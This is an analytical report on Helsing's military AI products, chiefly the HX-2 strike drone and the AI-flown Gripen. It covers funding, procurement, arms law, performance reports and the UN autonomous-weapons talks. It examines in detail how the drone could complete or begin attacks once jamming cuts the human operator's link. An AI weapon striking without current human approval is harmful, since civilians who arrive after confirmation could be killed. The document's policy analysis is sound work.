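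Helsing claims "human-level capabilities" for Centaur, but neither its announcement nor Saab's includes a count of wins and losses. Saab called the combination market-ready, although Sprenger (2025), in *Saab, Helsing let Gripen fighter fly with AI in charge*, reports that it still needs development and suits only "mature" Gripen customers. The flights are good evidence that software can handle a real fighter's sensors and controls, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform in war, because an enemy is harder to prepare for than a friendly pilot in a planned exercise.

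### Owners, money and orders

Helsing raised $1.8 billion in July 2026 at a valuation of $18 billion, according to *Helsing raises $1.8bn backed by Goldman and Lightspeed* (Coulter, 2026). Two American investors, Dragoneer and Lightspeed, led the round. *Latham Advises Dragoneer on Helsing’s US$1.8 Billion Series E* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) lists JPMorganChase and Canada's public pension fund among the other investors. Helsing published no accounts with the announcement, and Resilience Media didn't know whether the company was profitable.

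Entrepreneur Loop's *Europe’s Defense AI Giant Helsing Funding Nears $1.2B at $18B Valuation* (2026) cited an unnamed person familiar with the plans, who in May put European ownership at roughly 80%. If all the money raised in July went into new shares, that round's investors bought about 10% of the company, and the European share would have fallen only to about 72% even if none of them were European. The largest known European backers include Prima Materia, Spotify co-founder Daniel Ek's investment firm, which led the €600 million round in 2025. Saab held 5% that year.

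The firm orders in Helsing's €268 million German drone contract of February 2026 cover only the drones needed for qualification, the tests a weapon must pass before the armed forces may use it. Parliament allowed series purchases only after qualification, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026). The contract also includes options worth up to another €1 billion, UA.News reported, though Sacra describes €1 billion as a cap for each producer.

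Sweden's defence procurement agency paid for the Gripen project, and Britain's defence ministry has several contracts with Helsing. James Heappey, a former British armed forces minister, has become an adviser to the company. The ministry told ACOBA, the committee that vetted former ministers' new jobs, that he had made no decisions specific to Helsing while in office.

In July 2025 Helsing could make 450 HX-2s a month at its factory in southern Germany, or 1,000 with more staff. By January 2026 it was sending several hundred a month to Ukraine. For comparison, Ukraine launched more than 10,000 American-made Hornet drones in the summer of 2026, or over 3,300 a month, according to Channel 24's *Альтернатива Starlink чи маркетинг*.

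### Sovereignty and the choice of customers

Helsing argues that democracies need their own defence technology if they are to decide for themselves how to use force. Its *Dedication To Mission* states that open societies that care about ethics can't leave the development of advanced weapons to others, and that their governments must be able to understand and audit the technology. An army that buys a closed system abroad may have to accept the foreign supplier's choice of when the software requires approval.

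The best example of such control is from 4 November 2026, when Helsing gave Germany's procurement office the source code of a mission operating system for combat aircraft (hartpunkt, *Combat Fighter System of Systems Nucleus*, 2026). With the code and skilled engineers, the state can look for faults. If its rights allow, it can also change the software or hire another company to develop it. Germany would still have its copy if an unwelcome owner took over Helsing. It isn't public whether Germany will get the same access to the HX-2's software.

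A government that has the source code can remove safeguards as well as check them. Helsing's argument therefore supports democratic control over ethical limits, but doesn't guarantee strict ones. A parliament that wants a person to approve every strike would have to require it by law or in the contract.

Helsing uses quantitative and qualitative guidelines to choose the democracies it sells to, and says staff can challenge its decisions. Its ethics page doesn't give a cut-off or list approved countries. If a customer's new government jailed judges and cancelled an election, Helsing could refuse further orders and withhold software updates, but the drones already delivered would probably still fly. Helsing therefore has the most influence before delivery, just as an AI developer does before it publishes a model's weights.

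Other European companies have chosen different rules. Blackshark's Putz told BeBeez that selling only to democracies "breaks down in practice", because disaster relief, for example, often takes place elsewhere. His company's ethics council judges each case. Origin Robotics, a Latvian start-up, leaves the decision to the authorities that grant export licences. Helsing's rule is stricter than relying on licences alone, but outsiders can't check how Helsing applies it.

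### The partnership with Mistral

In February 2025, Helsing and Mistral announced that they would develop vision-language-action models for defence. These models take images and written instructions and produce actions. For example, an operator could tell a surveillance drone to watch a bridge and report any armoured vehicles, instead of setting each camera movement by hand.

There is little public evidence of what Helsing's partnership with Mistral has produced. In 2025, the product menu on Helsing's website listed Altra, the HX-2, Centaur and Cirra, but no joint product with Mistral. The two companies may be working on classified projects, or the partnership may have produced only research. The French armed forces use Mistral's models under a separate agreement, so this isn't evidence that the partnership succeeded.

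If a joint model is used in a weapon, ambiguous written instructions will become a safety problem of their own. "Stop anything crossing the bridge", for example, could mean blocking traffic or destroying it. A cautious design would display the model's interpretation and require approval before any irreversible action.

### The rules that replace the AI Act

The AI Act's exclusion for purely military systems also covers those used exclusively for defence or national security. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Act's preamble treats international law as the better framework for lethal force. The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not its manufacturer. At a trade fair in February 2026, Helsing stressed that many of its technologies also have civilian uses (Barone, 2026, *Helsing’s HX 2 simulator at Enforce Tac*). If a police force used Helsing's software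 to recognise people in a crowd, the Act would generally apply.

The law of armed conflict requires anyone planning an attack to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and take feasible precautions. These duties fall on people and states, so an officer can't meet them by showing that the software usually recognises tanks.

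Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires its parties, which include Germany, France, Britain and Ukraine, to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. They don't have to publish the result. Helsing can update the HX-2's software over the air, which makes review harder because an update that changes how the drone selects or pursues a target could make an earlier review out of date.

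Arms exports from Germany need a government licence. Officials consider factors such as human rights in the receiving country and the risk of worsening a conflict. The licence determines who can receive a drone, but usually has little to do with how the drone's software behaves.

Procurement tests come closest to checking the behaviour itself. According to the German procurement office's *Loitering Munition* (2026), the German armed forces held live-fire trials in November 2026, mainly at a test centre in Meppen, to check whether the drone hit its assigned target and whether the warhead worked. Höller reported that the office didn't disclose how many drones were fired or how many hit. The contract contains termination criteria, which could be valuable if they cover safety as well as performance.

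The published account does not cover whether the drone can refrain from striking. Testers could find out by letting it begin an approved attack on an empty tank, then moving a dummy ambulance next to the tank. They could repeat the test with the radio link cut.

### One approved target and a jammed link

Military writers say that a person is "in the loop" if a weapon can't attack without that person's approval, and "on the loop" if it attacks unless the person stops it. Helsing's *HX-2* promises a human "in or on the loop for all critical decisions". This covers two quite different degrees of control while the radio works. Once an enemy jams the radio, a person on the loop can no longer stop an attack.

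The table describes an attack based on the account co-founder Niklas Köhler gave journalists, as reported in UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status*. The last column adds what would happen if the enemy had already jammed the link.

| Step | Who decides | With the link jammed |
|---|---|---|
| Target report with position and description | A person, perhaps prompted by software | Drone keeps a report it already has |
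| Launch | Operator | Drone keeps flying if jamming starts later |
| Flight to the area | Software | Drone navigates by its map |
| Search for the reported target | Software | Drone can search, but the operator can't see the result |
| Confirmation of the target | Operator | Operator can't confirm |
| Final attack | Software, which the operator might be able to override | Drone finishes alone |

Suppose an operator confirms a tank beside a farm when the HX-2 is 1.8 kilometres away. At its top speed of 220 kilometres an hour, it will arrive in about 30 seconds. Five seconds later a jammer cuts the link, and then an ambulance stops next to the tank. The operator would call off the attack if they knew, but they can't see the ambulance or reach the drone. Published descriptions of the HX-2 don't mention a function that would recognise such a change and abort the attack, so the drone would probably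 continue.

The operator may still have acted lawfully. The law requires her to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive, but she has no way of learning this. The important precautions therefore come earlier. Her commander has to consider how likely civilians are to arrive during those 30 seconds, and she should confirm the target as late as she safely can.

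An artillery shell can't be recalled either, so an attack that nobody can stop in its last half-minute isn't new. The HX-2 may even be safer when a tank moves away, because the drone can follow the tank instead of hitting the place it has left. But if the tank drives into a school courtyard, the drone may follow it there, even though the operator approved an attack on a tank in a field.

Planned improvements could make this harder. A vehicle's crew can currently make the drone miss by hiding behind smoke and then moving. Köhler suggested that a future HX-2 could wait for the smoke to clear and attack again. This would make the drone more effective, but if the link were still jammed, it would be acting on an approval given several minutes earlier, for a scene that may have changed. An approval could instead expire after, say, 40 seconds, and the drone would break off unless the operator renewed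 the approval.

A link failure is more serious if it happens before the operator confirms the target. Helsing says the HX-2 can "search for, re-identify and engage targets" without a signal. That could mean only that it completes an attack the operator has confirmed, or that it identifies the reported tank and attacks on its own. In the second case, the operator's last decision would be to launch, and another vehicle could take the tank's place during the flight, which takes at least 27 minutes over 100 kilometres.

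Helsing told reporters in July 2025 that letting AI decide to attack was technically feasible, but that it left this decision to humans for ethical reasons. If that rule also applies when the communications link is down, the HX-2 drone must break off any attack that a human has not yet confirmed. Helsing could clarify this by publishing what the drone does when it loses the link before confirmation and whether a customer can change that setting.

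An operator with a working link to the drones may still make careless decisions. In its launch announcement, Helsing says one person can control a swarm of HX-2s. If six drones find targets in the same minute, the operator has ten seconds for each. Helsing acknowledges that how well a person can scrutinise AI depends on mental workload, fatigue, screen design and how reliable the system seems. An operator who has seen the software be right 200 times is likely to approve the next target faster, even if the software has misidentified a tractor as a target.

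### How the HX-2 has performed

Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that jamming had cut the link to HX-2s near the front in Ukraine. According to an internal German defence ministry presentation dated 20 November 2025, which Bloomberg also reported, the drone had trouble taking off in tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment for unmanned systems and lacked some of the AI tools meant to help it fly without a pilot. Germany, which was paying for the drones, didn't plan to order more until Ukraine showed interest, according to Trud's *Украйна спира разширяването на поръчките за дронове на Helsing*.

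Helsing said it knew of no such presentation and rejected most of the findings, including the high failure rate at launch. Forsal.pl's *Niemiecki startup pod ścianą. Nowy dron oblał testy w Ukrainie* reported that the company called the documented results of the first flights promising and said it was too early for firm conclusions. Neither defence ministry confirmed the presentation's contents.

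One of the missing tools may have been left out deliberately. Fiorenza reports in *Ukraine conflict* that a Helsing manager said in July 2025 that Ukraine wouldn't use automatic target recognition, to avoid hitting civilian sites such as kindergartens. It is unclear whether this was among the tools in the German presentation, but his remark shows that Ukraine saw a danger in letting software identify targets, even though it was at war and had strong reason to want effective weapons.

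Origo's *300 millió eurós üzlet* (2026) reports worse figures from leaked Ukrainian documents: only about a quarter of the HX-2s at the front had managed to take off, mainly because of catapult failures, and the hit rate was 36%. If both figures describe the same drones, the 36% must refer to those that took off, so about 9% of all the drones hit their targets (0.25 × 0.36). Helsing called the data misleading or outdated.

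The company also replied that Ukraine had used only a low double-digit number of HX-2s, too few to judge, and that the drone had hit nearly 100% of its targets in German and British army tests, according to Yeni Akit's *Türkiye'den TB2 SİHA almaları gündeme gelmişti! Kendi İHA'ları resmen çuvalladı*. Helsing is right that such a sample gives only a rough hit rate. If 9 of 25 drones hit, for example, the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from 20% to 55%. But even that result would be hard to reconcile with a rate near 100% under the same conditions. Probably either conditions at the front were much harder than on the test ranges, or the drones in Ukraine had faults that those in the tests didn't.

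Later reports are more favourable to Helsing. Rozouvan (2026), in *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*, found growing interest among Ukrainian units that October. Sources in Ukraine's defence establishment told Janes that crews had flown thousands of combat missions with the HX-2 since October 2025 and that it resisted Russian jamming well. Most of those missions must have come after Helsing's count of a few dozen at most. Analysts at Defense Express warned that these claims were hard to verify independently.

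The HX-2 has probably improved a great deal since 2025, as new weapons often do in a war. The public record still mostly covers launches, jamming and hits. It doesn't show how often the HX-2 attacks the wrong target, the figure that matters most for civilians.

### The UN talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. States have discussed such a treaty for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a treaty.

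On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on elements for a possible instrument but didn't settle its legal form, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). At a conference in Geneva that ended early on 21 November, the parties gave the group two more years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. They didn't agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted them to conclude by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding treaty was "still open", according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

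Russia had dragged out the talks and the United States had opposed binding rules, while more than 100 states wanted a treaty, according to a Guardian report relayed by LB.ua. Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol, so it evidently didn't regard legal limits as incompatible with defending itself, even while under attack by Russian drones.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly, and to restrict the rest. The ban would probably not cover an HX-2 that attacks a tank only after an operator confirms the target, but it would probably cover one that searches for soldiers after losing its link. The same drone could do either depending on its software settings, so inspectors would need access to the software as well as the aircraft.

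### What Europe would give up

Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, warns of unlawful killings, biased algorithms and attacks for which nobody is held accountable. The groups want binding rules before armies depend on autonomous weapons. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the UN human rights office also says armed groups and criminals could obtain weapons that target people. That danger is greatest with cheap drones whose software anyone can copy.

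Supporters of military AI reply that an enemy will use it anyway. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force, said after flying in an AI-controlled F-16 that it was "a security risk not to have it". According to a pro-Russian research group, Russia had already used the Lancet, a comparable strike drone, more than 3,400 times. If European drones crashed whenever Russia jammed their radios, Europe would need many more of them, or soldiers would have to go closer to the enemy.

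This is a strong argument for letting the drone navigate without satellites and complete an attack that a person has confirmed. It is a much weaker argument for letting the drone choose its own target, because the HX-2 can resist jamming in the first two ways. The disagreement depends largely on how often an operator would lose contact before confirming a target. Requiring confirmation would waste few drones if Ukrainian reports of Helsing's jam-resistant radio link are accurate, but many more if Russia learned to jam that link most of the time.

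Speed could also make confirmation impractical. A ship's crew facing dozens of incoming missiles may have no time to approve each shot, and shooting down a missile over the sea rarely endangers civilians. When an HX-2 is searching for vehicles near a village, its operator usually has a few seconds to spare, and a mistake can kill civilians. A rule that allows more autonomy for the ship than for the HX-2 would preserve most of the military benefit while limiting the danger.

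Germany can adopt such a rule without waiting for the UN. Parliament still has to approve money for larger purchases of the HX-2, so it can require that the drone break off its attack if contact is lost before an operator confirms the target. The testers in Meppen could then check this by jamming the link.
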